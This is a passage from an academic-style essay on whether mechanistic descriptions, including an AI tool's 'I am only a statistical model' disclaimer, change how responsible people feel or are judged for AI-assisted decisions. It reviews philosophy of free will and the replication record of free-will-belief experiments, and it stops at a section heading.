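# Mechanistic Self-Descriptions and Human Responsibility in AI-Assisted Decisions

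## What counts as a mechanistic description, and what counts as responsibility

People usually explain an action by giving reasons for it, such as wanting to save money or thinking a bridge was safe. A mechanistic description instead explains behaviour by causes such as neurons, code or statistics, and leaves out reasons and choices. People sometimes describe themselves this way ("my brain did it"), and AI systems often produce similar descriptions of themselves ("as a large language model, I only..."). Praise and blame normally go to someone who chose, so a mechanistic self-description, which leaves out the choice, might change how responsible people feel for a decision or how much others blame them for it.

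In a hypothetical case, a caseworker in a benefits office opens a claim that an AI tool has given a high fraud score. Beside the score, the screen shows the text, "I am only a statistical model, the decision is yours." The caseworker stops the payment. The score turns out to be wrong, and an honest claimant goes a month without money. When a manager asks what happened, the caseworker says, "I only followed the score."

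Offices much like this one exist. Since about 2022, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions has used a machine learning tool, the Advances Model, to predict which new claims for advance payments are fraudulent. According to the barristers' magazine Counsel, the tool gives each claimant a risk score and flags those above a threshold for staff to review. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* quotes a department spokesperson: "Our AI tool does not replace human judgement." This is close to the line on the caseworker's screen, but it comes from the employer.

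The caseworker is a human in the loop, someone who must approve, or can override, an automated output before it takes effect. Gilman, in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, reports that Michigan's MiDAS system accused over 40,000 people of unemployment insurance fraud in two years with no human involvement, and that an audit later found 93 percent of the accusations wrong. No caseworker there could claim to have only followed the score, because none reviewed it before the penalty was imposed.

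The two self-descriptions in the invented case could shift responsibility in opposite directions. The text on the screen describes the tool as a calculation that makes no choices. If the caseworker believes this, she was the only one deciding, and more of the responsibility is hers. Her own sentence describes her as a relay that receives a score and stops a payment. If her manager believes that, responsibility shifts away from her and towards the tool, its developers or the office that bought it.

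In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called the caseworker's move "computer as scapegoat". Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), a group that includes Nissenbaum, describe it as shifting blame to computer systems as if they were moral actors. The text on the caseworker's screen contradicts the idea that the system is a moral actor. A statistical model cannot take the blame, so if both sentences are true, the blame falls on her or on people outside the conversation.

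The tool's sentence also combines a description of the tool ("only a statistical model") with a statement about who decides ("the decision is yours"). An experiment using the whole sentence would not show which part affected people. Researchers have tested separate steps between an AI's description of itself and the responsibility its user feels, but no experiment seems to have tested them all together.

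### Mechanism, determinism and free will

Most philosophers of science now define a mechanism as a set of parts whose organised activities and interactions are responsible for some phenomenon, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015). "Responsible" here means only that the parts produce or underlie the phenomenon, not that they are to blame for it. Sunlight, warm ground and greenhouse gases form a mechanism that heats the air. A fraud model is also a mechanism. It might weight entries from a claim form based on past cases, add them up and compare the total with a threshold.

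This definition does not require a mechanism to do the same thing every time. The philosophers who framed it left out regularity to make room for mechanisms that work only once or irregularly. *Against Regular and Irregular Characterizations of Mechanisms* (2022) objects that a mechanism with no regularity at all is no help in predicting or intervening, and argues for a stochastic account, in which mechanisms work with certain probabilities. Both views allow for chance. *Mechanism and Chance*, a dissertation on the life sciences, gives signal transmission between nerve cells as one example of a stochastic mechanism. So someone who says "my brain did it" has described a mechanism but has not claimed that the brain could have done only one thing.

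Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature allow only one future. A programmer who calls a program deterministic is making a much narrower claim, that the same input gives the same output. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from predictability and from fatalism, the view that certain things will happen no matter what anyone does. A chaotic system can obey strict laws and still be unpredictable, and parts of the world could be easy to predict even if determinism were false. A model's success at predicting fraud is therefore not evidence for determinism. Philosophers and physicists disagree about whether determinism is true, and even about whether anyone could find out.

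The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) describes free will as "a significant kind of control over one's actions". Philosophers have mostly identified two elements in it, the freedom to do otherwise and self-determination (being the source of one's actions). Psychologists usually measure free will belief, which is how far someone agrees on a questionnaire that people choose and control their actions. The scores are not evidence about whether free will exists.

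Incompatibilists hold that if determinism is true, nobody has free will. The best-known case for this is the Consequence Argument, which Peter van Inwagen put informally in 1983. If determinism is true, our acts follow from the laws of nature and events in the remote past. Neither the laws nor what happened before we were born is up to us, so our acts are not up to us either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* (2004) also gives an argument about sources, which does not mention alternatives. On this argument, a person acts freely only if she is the ultimate source of the act, so that something necessary for it begins with her. Under determinism, conditions sufficient for everything she does were in place before her birth.

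Compatibilists hold that people can have free will even if determinism is true. Hobbes and Hume argued that the opposite of freedom is constraint, and that being caused to act is not in itself a constraint. In 1930, Moritz Schlick argued that a man is unfree when someone locks him up or points a gun at him. Early compatibilists took "she could have done otherwise" to mean that she would have done otherwise had she chosen to. A problem for this reading is cases like that of Danielle, who is psychologically incapable of wanting to touch a blond dog. When her father offers her a blond puppy and a black one, she happily takes the black one. She would have picked up the blond puppy had she wanted to, but she could not want to, so it seems wrong to say that she was able to. Some later compatibilists have tried to repair the conditional, and others deny that responsibility requires alternatives.

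The usual support for that denial is Harry Frankfurt's 1969 example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* retells. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and stands ready to interfere with Jones's thinking if he wavers. Jones never wavers and acts for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones seems responsible although he could not have done otherwise. Critics ask how Black can be sure in advance what Jones will do. If Black can be sure because determinism is true, the example assumes what incompatibilists dispute. Otherwise, Jones may have had an alternative after all. Frankfurt later said his main point was the narrower one that making an action unavoidable is different from bringing it about.

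That narrower point is the useful one for the benefits office. The score was high, the office had a rule about high scores, and forty files were waiting. These facts caused the caseworker to stop the payment, and they were also her reasons for stopping it. Even if her choice was determined, it was still a choice. An incompatibilist can accept all of this and reply that, if it was determined, it was not free.

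### What "responsible" can mean

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several senses of "responsibility", and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) applies them to AI. Someone can be a cause of an outcome, have the tasks and duties of a role, be liable to legal sanction, or be morally responsible. On that account, an AI system can have tasks but no moral or legal duties, because it is neither a legal person nor a moral agent. Experiments and institutions need a slightly different set of senses.

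| Kind | What it asks | In the caseworker's case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Who or what helped to bring the outcome about? | The tool, its developers, the office and the caseworker all did |
| Felt responsibility | How responsible does a person say they are for an outcome they had a part in? | The caseworker's rating of herself |
| Attributed responsibility | How responsible do observers say someone is? | The rating that the claimant or a newspaper reader would give her |
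| Formal accountability | Who must answer for the decision, by law or by an organisation's rules? | Perhaps the office alone, perhaps the caseworker as well |

Someone can cause an outcome without being open to blame for it. This is true of a small child, and of an adult who flips a switch with no reason to expect the explosion that follows. It is less settled whether someone can be answerable for an outcome they did not help cause. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* treats a causal part as necessary for both moral responsibility and legal liability. *What's my role?* (2024), which applies the same senses of responsibility to safety-critical systems, allows for vicarious responsibility with no causal contribution. For example, a benefits office may have to remedy its employee's mistake even if no manager ever saw the file.

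Felt responsibility is easy to confuse with conscientiousness. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* uses the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea of a "sense of responsibility", the habit of thinking ahead about what one's actions may do to others. A rating of felt responsibility after the event captures less than this. The article reports a study of self-driving vehicles in which respondents generally accepted responsibility for the vehicle, but the more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take back control.

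The table leaves out moral responsibility, meaning whether the caseworker really deserves blame. Ratings cannot settle that question, because every observer could blame her and still be mistaken.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that the person acted freely, and the knowledge (or "epistemic") condition requires that she was aware of what she was doing.

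The caseworker had some control, because nobody coerced her and she could have let the payment go through. How much control she had depends on how the office works. If she gets ninety seconds for each file, or if her manager marks down staff who overrule the score, she can still overrule it, but doing so is harder.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel more responsible when they have more choices. In the experiment, 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. The screen listed six possible actions each time, and an AI left six, four, two or only one of them selectable, depending on the group. The last emergency ended in a crash whatever the participant did, so everyone had a bad outcome to judge. Participants with a single selectable action felt less responsible than the others, but the researchers found no difference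 between having two actions and having six. Everyone could also refuse all the actions, but people did so in under 2 percent of decisions, which the researchers think was probably because refusing could not save the drone. On this evidence, the caseworker's two real options should be enough for her to feel responsible, though her decision affects someone's rent and the drone task had no such stakes. The experiment also did not vary what the AI said about itself, so it did not test whether such descriptions change how responsible people feel.

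Her case is harder to judge when we consider what she knew. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre and starts a treadmill. Mary, who is standing on it, falls and breaks an arm. To be blameworthy, John may need to be aware of what he is doing, what makes it wrong, what could follow from it, and what he could do instead. The caseworker knew that she was stopping a payment and that people live on such payments. She also knew from the text on her screen that she could decide otherwise. But she did not know that this claimant was honest, and that is a better defence than "I only followed the score", which sounds like a claim that she had no control.

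Ignorance is a poor excuse if it is the person's own fault. Suppose John took the button for a light switch because he had thrown away the staff booklet and ignored the warning sign above it. Most philosophers would still blame him. So it matters whether the caseworker skipped the training on the tool's error rate, and whether ten minutes with the file would have cleared the claimant. Sometimes the user has no way to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) mentions American judges who relied on risk scores in sentencing without fully understanding how the software calculated them, in part because the algorithm was proprietary. A judge may be at fault for relying on such a score, even though no one could blame the judge for failing to read secret code.

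Michael Zimmerman and other philosophers argue for a stricter test, under which a person is to blame for her ignorance only if she knew, when she skipped the training or ignored the sign, that doing so was wrong. This test would excuse much of what people ordinarily condemn. Opponents answer that it would let anyone escape blame by not thinking about whether they were doing wrong. Their objection seems fair in the case of a caseworker who clears sixty files without thinking.

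### Responsibility among several parties

The caseworker was one of many contributors to the mistake, which makes it difficult to say who was responsible for what. Writers on computing call this the problem of many hands. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Leveson and Turner, who analysed the accidents, found software errors, inadequate testing, bad interface design and overconfidence in the software, and concluded that it was hard to blame any single person.

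Responsibility diffusion is the fall in one party's responsibility when others share in the decision. Psychologists know it best from studies of bystanders. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students alone in small rooms to talk over an intercom with other students, whose voices were actually recordings. One voice seemed to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 percent went for help before the voice cut out. The share fell to 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and to 31 percent among those who thought four others were. Darley and Latané suggested that the presence of others spreads both the duty to help and the blame for not helping, and lets each listener assume someone else is already on the way. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* reports that later experiments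 have confirmed the effect many times, citing a review of 105 studies.

Darley and Latané measured how fast people acted and inferred the drop in felt responsibility. The students in the larger groups told them afterwards that the other listeners had made no difference. It is also not obvious that a fraud score works like another bystander, since a score cannot go for help as a listener could have. Still, it is easy to suppose that someone has already dealt with a claim when a tool has checked it.

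### Reading the experiments

Most experiments on responsibility ask people for a rating and compare the averages of two groups. An effect size, written d or g, is the difference between the averages in standard deviations, and the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread. *Willingness to help women victims of intimate partner violence*, a scenario study from Spain, offers a worked example. Participants who imagined being the only witness to the violence rated the bystander's responsibility at 5.45 on average. Those who imagined other witnesses gave 5.14. The standard deviation was about 1.53 in both groups, so

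d = (5.45 − 5.14) / 1.53 ≈ 0.20

By convention, an effect size of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen lone witness will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. The two groups did not differ reliably in whether they said they would call the police or help the victim, so a change in responsibility ratings does not necessarily bring a change in conduct.

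A confidence interval shows how precise a study's estimate is. Researchers compute a 95 percent interval by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of every 100 repetitions of the study. The Spanish study had more than 1,500 participants, and the interval around its result runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.30. The interval excludes zero, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the result, even though the effect is small. Darley and Latané had just 13 students at each end of their comparison. A rough interval around the 54-point gap between 85 and 31 percent runs from 22 to 86 points, which is good evidence of an effect but only a loose estimate of its size.

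Intervals mislead when researchers try several analyses and publish only the one that gave the result they wanted. Preregistration guards against this by having the team record its hypotheses, sample size and analysis before it collects data. Faas and colleagues preregistered the drone experiment. They calculated that 271 participants would give them a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, recruited 280, and dropped six under rules they had fixed beforehand. Many older psychology experiments were not preregistered, including early studies of free will belief whose results other teams have struggled to repeat.

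## Does doubting free will make people behave or judge differently?

Some scientists and philosophers argue that brains are mechanisms, so nobody acts freely and nobody deserves blame. Their argument resembles the excuse "my brain did it," but it covers every act rather than a single one. Since the 1990s, popular books and magazines have brought this argument to a wide public, and psychologists have studied how it affects readers. Early experiments suggested that it makes readers cheat more, help less and punish less, but later and much larger experiments have mostly failed to find these effects.

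None of these experiments involved AI. They matter for AI-assisted decisions because one way a mechanistic description could change responsibility is by lowering people's belief in free will, which would then have to change how they act or judge others. There is fairly good evidence that descriptions can lower this belief, at least for a few minutes, but much weaker evidence that this changes how people act or judge others.

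### The early experiments

Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published the best-known experiments on this question in 2008. In Experiment 1, which Nadelhoffer, Shepard and colleagues describe in *Does encouraging a belief in determinism increase cheating?*, 30 participants read one of two passages by the biologist Francis Crick. One passage described people mechanistically and denied that they have free will. The other was about consciousness and did not mention free will. Participants then filled in a free will questionnaire and did 20 arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenter told them that, because of a programming glitch, each answer would appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to solve the problems honestly. Those who had read the passage against free will reported much weaker belief in free will (d = 1.20) and let the answers appear more often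 (d = 0.88).

Participants in this experiment could cheat by doing nothing, so a passage that merely made people listless would have had the same result. Experiment 2 therefore made cheating take some effort. Its 122 participants were in five groups, three of which could cheat. Each of those three groups read a different set of 15 statements, which supported free will, supported determinism or had nothing to do with either, and spent a minute thinking about each statement. They then worked on 15 problems from an American graduate entrance exam for a dollar per correct answer, and a ruse let them overpay themselves with no apparent risk of getting caught. The other two groups did the problems with no chance to cheat, and one of them read the determinism statements first, in case the statements simply made people better at the problems. The group that read the determinism statements and could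 cheat took home more money than the other four groups (d = 0.84).

Roy Baumeister and two colleagues reported a similar pattern for helping in 2009. *It Is Belief in Dualism, and Not Free Will, That Best Predicts Helping* (Genschow, 2023) summarises the two studies. In one, 64 people read sentences supporting free will, supporting determinism or about neither, and then rated how likely they were to help in six situations. The determinism group was less willing to help than either of the other groups. In the other study, which was correlational, 52 people said how many hours they would give to help a student whose parents had died in a car accident. People who believed more strongly in free will offered more hours. The 2009 paper also reported more aggression among people whose belief in free will the researchers had tried to weaken.

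Philosophers had already disagreed about whether such changes would be bad. In 2000 Saul Smilansky warned that weakening people's belief in free will would destroy the basis of moral behaviour, with catastrophic consequences. The cheating results fit his warning, since people who think nobody could ever have acted otherwise already have an excuse for cheating.

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen were more hopeful in 2004. They distinguished retributive punishment, which makes offenders suffer because they deserve it, from consequentialist punishment, which aims to deter other people or reform the offender. They argued that only retribution depends on the strong kind of free will that mechanistic science threatens. A judge who rejects that kind of free will can still lock up a dangerous man to protect the public, but she no longer has a reason to want him to suffer. If the public came to think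 like this judge, punishment would become less vengeful, which Greene and Cohen would welcome.

Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) tested this prediction in *Free Will and Punishment*. They first surveyed 244 Americans and found that those who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution, but not of consequentialist punishment. They then ran an experiment in which 46 students read either the Crick passage against free will or a neutral one. The students then read about a man who had beaten someone to death and would go through an almost perfectly effective rehabilitation programme. In the story, prison would have no further deterrent effect, so any prison time after the programme would be pure retribution. Students who had read the passage against free will recommended about five years in prison on average, compared with about ten for the others (d = 0.82).

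A further experiment by the same team comes closer to testing whether a mechanistic description of people in general, on its own, lowers the responsibility that observers attribute to one of them. Its 88 participants each read two articles in the style of popular science magazines. Half read about brain-imaging research on how actions relate to conscious intentions, and the other half read about nuclear power and headache remedies. None of the articles mentioned free will, morality or responsibility. Participants who had read about the brain gave the same fictional killer a shorter sentence (d = 0.45) and blamed him less, averaging 5.48 against 6.03 on a seven-point scale (d = 0.52). The description seemed to lower the responsibility they attributed to him, though they still blamed him a lot.

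By 2014 the evidence that doubting free will changes behavior and judgment looked strong. Researchers had assigned people to texts at random, so differences in character could not easily explain the results, and they had found effects on cheating, helping, aggression and punishment using several texts. In Experiment 2 of Vohs and Schooler, people who believed less in free will also paid themselves more, as one would expect if the belief affected their behavior.

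The weakness of these experiments was their small samples. If the 30 participants in Experiment 1 were evenly split, a rough 95 percent interval around its effect on cheating runs from 0.1 to 1.6. In the experiment with the magazine articles, the results for blame and sentencing only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, p < 0.05 (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04), and the difference in free will belief just missed it (p = 0.07). The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the text had no effect.

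### Larger samples, smaller effects

Embley, Johnson and Giner-Sorolla repeated Vohs and Schooler's Experiment 1 for the Open Science Collaboration, a project that repeated 100 published psychology studies. They found no effect on cheating. Defenders of the original complained, plausibly, that the Crick passage is hard to understand and that the questionnaire measured belief in free will unreliably.

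*Many Labs 5* tested both complaints. It randomly assigned 621 participants to a close copy of the earlier replication or to a revised version with an easier text and a new questionnaire. The new questionnaire was more reliable, but the revisions did not change the outcome. Across both versions, the texts did not change free will belief (d = 0.06), and the difference in cheating was 0.08, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.22. That interval is consistent with a small effect but not with one close to the original 0.88. Unlike in the original Experiment 2, people who expressed lower free will belief were no more likely to cheat.

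Nadelhoffer and colleagues ran five studies online, four of them preregistered. The table gives the average score participants reported on the 15-question test in the studies that measured cheating.

| Study | Participants | Text | Free will belief | Reported score, anti-free-will group | Reported score, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 162 | 15 statements, 30 seconds each | No reliable change | Not measured | Not measured |
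| 2 | 283 | Crick passage | No reliable change | 9.52 | 10.34 |
| 3 | 268 | Crick passage | No reliable change | 9.78 | 10.08 |
| 4 | 804 | 15 statements, 60 seconds each | Fell (d = −0.13) | Not measured | Not measured |
| 5 | 982 | 15 statements | Fell (d = −0.15) | 9.88 | 10.11 |

In the three studies with a test, participants worked on paper, saw the correct answers and reported their own scores. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but a group that cheated more should have reported higher scores. In all three studies, the group that had read material against free will reported slightly lower scores. None of these differences was statistically significant, so they do not show that doubting free will makes people more honest. But Study 5 was large enough to be informative. Based on its averages and spread, that group's scores were about 0.07 standard deviations lower, with a rough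 interval from 0.19 lower to 0.06 higher, so an increase in cheating of even 0.1 standard deviations looks unlikely in that setting.

In the original study, Vohs and Schooler paid a dollar for every answer, whereas Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave a $10 bonus to the ten highest scorers, so a participant who added two points to a score of nine gained nothing. Reported scores also combine honest right answers with invented ones, so differences in ability can hide a small difference in lying. These are fair reasons to doubt that the studies could detect very slight cheating, but they don't explain how groups of about 25 people could have shown a large effect in 2008 when groups of 491 showed none.

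Studies of professionals as well as students cast doubt on the punishment results. In *Professional judges’ disbelief in free will does not decrease punishment*, researchers gave judges a text arguing against free will. It weakened the judges' belief in free will but did not change their judgments.

### The meta-analysis of 145 experiments

Genschow points to a meta-analysis on belief in free will, which averages the results of many studies and gives more weight to the more precise ones. It found that the texts usually used to weaken this belief do so without affecting social behaviour. It covers 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Including unpublished work is valuable because experiments that find no effect often go unpublished.

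| Outcome | Experiments | Average effect (g) | 95% interval | After bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free will belief | 119 | −0.29 | −0.35 to −0.22 | −0.33 or −0.31 |
| Belief in determinism | 53 | 0.17 | 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.06 or 0.13 |
| Antisocial behaviour | 23 | 0.33 | 0.11 to 0.55 | 0 |
| Cheating | 8 | 0.39 | −0.12 to 0.91 | 0 |
| Conformity | 6 | 0.26 | −0.16 to 0.68 | 0 |
| Punishment | 9 | −0.15 | −0.36 to 0.07 | 0 |

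The texts clearly lowered free will belief, though not by much. The average drop was larger in published experiments (0.51) than in unpublished ones (0.23), but it was reliably different from zero in both. It was also much larger when the comparison group read a text in favour of free will (0.42) than when it read a neutral text (0.18).

The uncorrected averages for behaviour seem to support Smilansky's fear, but the largest effects came from the smallest experiments, which is a common sign of missing studies. The average effect on antisocial behaviour, a category that also includes prejudice and unwillingness to help, was 0.33. This is larger than the change in the belief that supposedly caused it.

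Suppose a text has no effect and journals print only significant results. An experiment with 15 people per group reaches significance only if its measured effect happens to be about 0.7 or more. With 400 people per group, about 0.14 is enough. The published small experiments will then all show large effects, and the average will be well above zero even though the true effect is zero.

The correction works backwards from this pattern. For each experiment, the analyst takes the effect and its standard error, which measures how far chance alone is likely to move the result. The standard error is about 0.37 with 15 people per group and 0.07 with 400. The analyst then fits a line through the experiments:

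effect = intercept + slope × standard error

If small and large experiments agree, the slope is near zero. For antisocial behaviour it was 3.01, so an experiment whose standard error was 0.1 higher tended to report an effect about 0.3 higher. The intercept is the effect that the line predicts at a standard error of zero, that is, for an imaginary experiment with unlimited participants. This is the corrected estimate. A standard error of 0.15 is typical for this literature, which averages about 90 people per group. If the line passes through the average effect at that point, then

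intercept = 0.33 − 3.01 × 0.15 ≈ −0.12

Taken literally, a negative intercept would mean that reading arguments against free will makes people behave slightly better. The meta-analysis treated such reversals as overcorrection and reported them as zero. It also fitted a second version of the line, using the square of the standard error instead of the standard error. The squared version tends to correct too little when there is no true effect, and the plain version tends to correct too much when there is one, so together they give a rough range. For antisocial behaviour, cheating, conformity and punishment, both versions gave zero.

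The method has weaknesses. Small experiments could have larger true effects, for example because an experimenter in a laboratory makes sure that people read the text carefully, while large experiments run online. The correction would then remove part of a true effect. However, the texts lowered free will belief about equally in laboratories and online, which is some evidence against this explanation. The corrected estimate is also an extrapolation, since no experiment has a standard error of zero, and it becomes unstable when the experiments are few or very different from one another. The corrections for cheating, conformity and punishment are little more than suggestive because each uses only six to nine experiments.

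A simpler check than fitting a line is to compare published and unpublished experiments. For antisocial behaviour, the average effect was 0.50 in published experiments and 0.15 in unpublished ones. The unpublished average was not reliably different from either zero or the published average. Missing studies probably explain much of the original 0.33, but nobody can say exactly how much.

The meta-analysts also used a p-curve, a method that includes only significant results. If there is no true effect, significant p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05. If there is a true effect, very small values such as 0.001 are more common than values such as 0.04. Across 49 experiments, the test narrowly supported a true effect in at least one of them, but the curve was almost flat, and the test failed once the most significant result was removed. A variant that used the second result from papers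 reporting several gave stronger support, which held after the same removal. Among the 23 experiments whose texts had demonstrably changed people's beliefs, the p-curve was inconclusive.

### How large an effect should anyone expect?

Most of these experiments were probably too small to detect a realistic effect. Suppose that a text lowers free will belief by 0.29 standard deviations, the average in the meta-analysis. Suppose also that the belief correlates with some outcome, such as honesty, at 0.3. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and 0.3 is an assumption made for the example. If the whole correlation exists because the belief causes the behaviour, the text should change the behaviour by

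0.29 × 0.3 ≈ 0.09 standard deviations

Experimenters usually aim for 80 percent statistical power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect. To reach that with two groups of equal size and the usual significance threshold, each group needs a number of people equal to about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. For the unrounded effect of 0.087, that is roughly 2,100 people per group. An experiment with 90 per group would have only about a 9 percent chance of detecting the effect, and any significant result would have to be about 0.3 or larger, more than three times the true value.

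The assumed correlation may be too high. Genschow ran five studies with 1,467 participants to test whether belief in free will correlates with helping, and found correlations of 0.13, 0.07, 0.09, 0.01 and 0.39. At 0.13, by the same calculation, a study would need about 11,000 people per group. The calculation also makes the 2008 results look odd, because the correlation would have to be about 0.73 for a change of 1.20 in belief to produce an effect of 0.88 on cheating.

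Even if it were real, an effect of 0.09 would be too small to predict whether a particular person will cheat after reading Crick. A randomly chosen reader of the anti-free-will text would behave worse than a randomly chosen reader of the other text about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The effect could still matter if a message reached millions of people, which is what worried Vohs and Schooler.

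### Weak texts and poor questionnaires

People who still think the belief matters can reply that ten minutes with a book excerpt is a poor imitation of losing one's belief in free will. Most participants arrive with a lifetime of feeling that they make choices. The texts also change other beliefs. In the meta-analysis they lowered belief in dualism, the view that people have minds or souls distinct from their bodies, about as much as they lowered free will belief. If one of these changes makes people behave worse and another makes them behave better, the two could cancel out. (The registered report *Relating free will beliefs and attitudes* found a more specific effect, in which the Crick text changed whether people believed in free will but not how much they valued it.)

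This reply has some force, because nobody has tested the effect of years of repeated exposure. But one comparison in the meta-analysis counts against it. If the belief drives the behaviour, experiments that confirmed a change in belief should have shown a larger effect on antisocial behaviour than those that did not. Their effect was no larger (0.30, compared with 0.37).

A fairer test is possible with existing materials. Eight experiments that combined a text with a list of statements lowered free will belief by 0.79 on average, although always compared with people who had read material supporting free will. If the belief correlates with behaviour at 0.3, this combination should change behaviour by about 0.24, which an experiment with 280 people per group could detect.

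Another reply is that the questionnaires were unreliable. Reliability measures how closely a questionnaire's items agree with one another, on a scale from 0 to 1. In Genschow's first study it was low, at 0.66 for free will belief and 0.68 for helping. Random error in two measures weakens the correlation between them, and the standard adjustment for this raises Genschow's correlation from 0.13 to about 0.19.

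Some of his samples raise a more serious doubt about what the questionnaire measures. In three of the five studies, people who agreed with the statements about free will also tended to agree with those about determinism, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.60. A compatibilist could consistently agree with both. But in one of these samples, the same people also tended to agree that fate has settled the future and that the future is unpredictable, so some of them may have been agreeing with whatever they read.

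Poor questionnaires don't explain the cheating experiments' problems, however. A researcher who randomly assigns people to read one of two texts can compare how much each group cheated without measuring belief in free will. An unreliable belief scale makes it harder to tell why a text affected cheating, but it doesn't hide the effect.

Failing to find an effect does not prove there is none, and how much this matters depends on the outcome. For cheating, two large replications are compatible with only a small effect. For punishment, however, the interval in the meta-analysis allows for a drop of up to 0.36, so Greene and Cohen's prediction could still be right in a modest form. Researchers have barely repeated the experiments on outcomes such as gratitude or the sense that life has meaning.

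New positive results continue to appear. In *Free will and trolley dilemmas* (2026), participants who had read a determinism text were less willing to pull a switch to divert a runaway trolley (p = 0.04) and less willing to help in a rescue scenario (p = 0.03), but no different in a dilemma about pushing someone off a footbridge. Testing three dilemmas raises the chance of a false positive, and neither p-value meets the 0.017 threshold that a common adjustment for three tests requires. *People who believe in free will tend to feel more positive* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports research suggesting that encouraging belief in free will may lift people's mood, but this doesn't show that it makes them more responsible.

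### Does the change in belief last?

Even the best-supported finding, that reading a text can lower belief in free will, has become less secure. In the meta-analysis, belief dropped by 0.38 when participants filled in the questionnaire right after reading and by 0.21 when they did another task first. The change in belief seems to fade within an hour, or perhaps participants stop thinking about what the experimenter wanted.

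Genschow, Protzko and Braem (2026) looked at longer periods in *Does reading an anti-free will text affect beliefs related to free will*, a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. In two experiments, people who had read a text against free will still reported lower belief in it the next day, and in one of these the difference remained a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers made sure that participants did not connect the later questionnaire with the earlier reading, and the lasting effect did not appear.

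The obvious explanation is a demand effect, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers expect. Those answers are easy to guess for a person who remembers reading that free will is an illusion and then gets a questionnaire about free will from the same team. The third experiment does not prove that the immediate change is also a demand effect. But most of the experiments behind the average of −0.29 used a questionnaire in the same session as the text, so the true change in belief may be smaller. Finding any effect on behaviour would then require even more than 2,100 participants per group.

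### People who already doubt free will

The link between free will belief and punishment has held up well in surveys, which study people's settled beliefs rather than the small, temporary changes studied in experiments with texts. *Free Will Belief Predicts Individual and Societal Punitiveness Across 44 Countries* surveyed 8,917 people, who read short stories about everyday wrongs such as lying or selfishness and rated how much the wrongdoer deserved punishment. People with stronger free will belief gave harsher ratings. Countries with higher average belief also had more support for the death penalty and higher rates of imprisonment. *Exploring free will beliefs and attitudes towards punishment* compared 328 people in Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom and found that stronger believers chose harsher sentences for a hypothetical crime.

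These results cannot show that the belief causes the harshness. In the American survey by Shariff and colleagues, conservative views on social issues predicted support for retribution more strongly than free will belief did, and accounting for such factors reduced the link with free will belief by about a third. Causation could also run the other way, if people who want to punish find it convenient to think that wrongdoers chose freely. The comparison between countries is even weaker evidence, because it has only 44 data points and countries with high imprisonment differ from the rest in crime, wealth, religion and law.

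*Accepting free will doesn't exist may make us less hateful and ashamed*, an article in Rationale by the survey's author, describes two experiments he ran with Brock Bastian. In one, 260 people wrote about a time they had hurt someone. Those who then read arguments against free will forgave themselves more than those who read that humans have free will. In the other, 262 people wrote about someone who had hurt them, and those who read the arguments against free will felt less hatred and more forgiveness. In both experiments, participants still agreed that they, or the person who had hurt them, were responsible and at fault.

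The experiment on self-forgiveness comes closest to testing felt responsibility, because people were judging something they had really done. They felt better about it without feeling less responsible. With about 130 people per group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a drop in felt responsibility of 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison group read text in favour of free will, so some of the difference in forgiveness may come from those readers becoming harder on themselves.

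People can doubt free will and still blame themselves and others as before. Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) suggest that this is because people judge a particular wrongdoer by whether he was able to choose, without drawing on their general opinion about free will.

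## When a mechanistic explanation excuses a person

Most people would excuse a driver who hits a cyclist during his first epileptic seizure, but not one who hits a cyclist while texting. Brain processes produced both drivers' movements, so a general belief that brains are mechanisms cannot explain the difference. It seems to depend on whether the driver's own reasons and choices played any part in the crash. On this view, a mechanistic explanation excuses someone only if the mechanism it describes seems to bypass their reasons and choices.

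The main experiments on this idea measured attributed responsibility by having people read about or watch a stranger and say how much the stranger was to blame. None involved an AI tool. The experimenters also presented the mechanistic descriptions as established fact. The descriptions did not come from the person facing blame, who would have an obvious motive for offering one.

### General beliefs and particular choices

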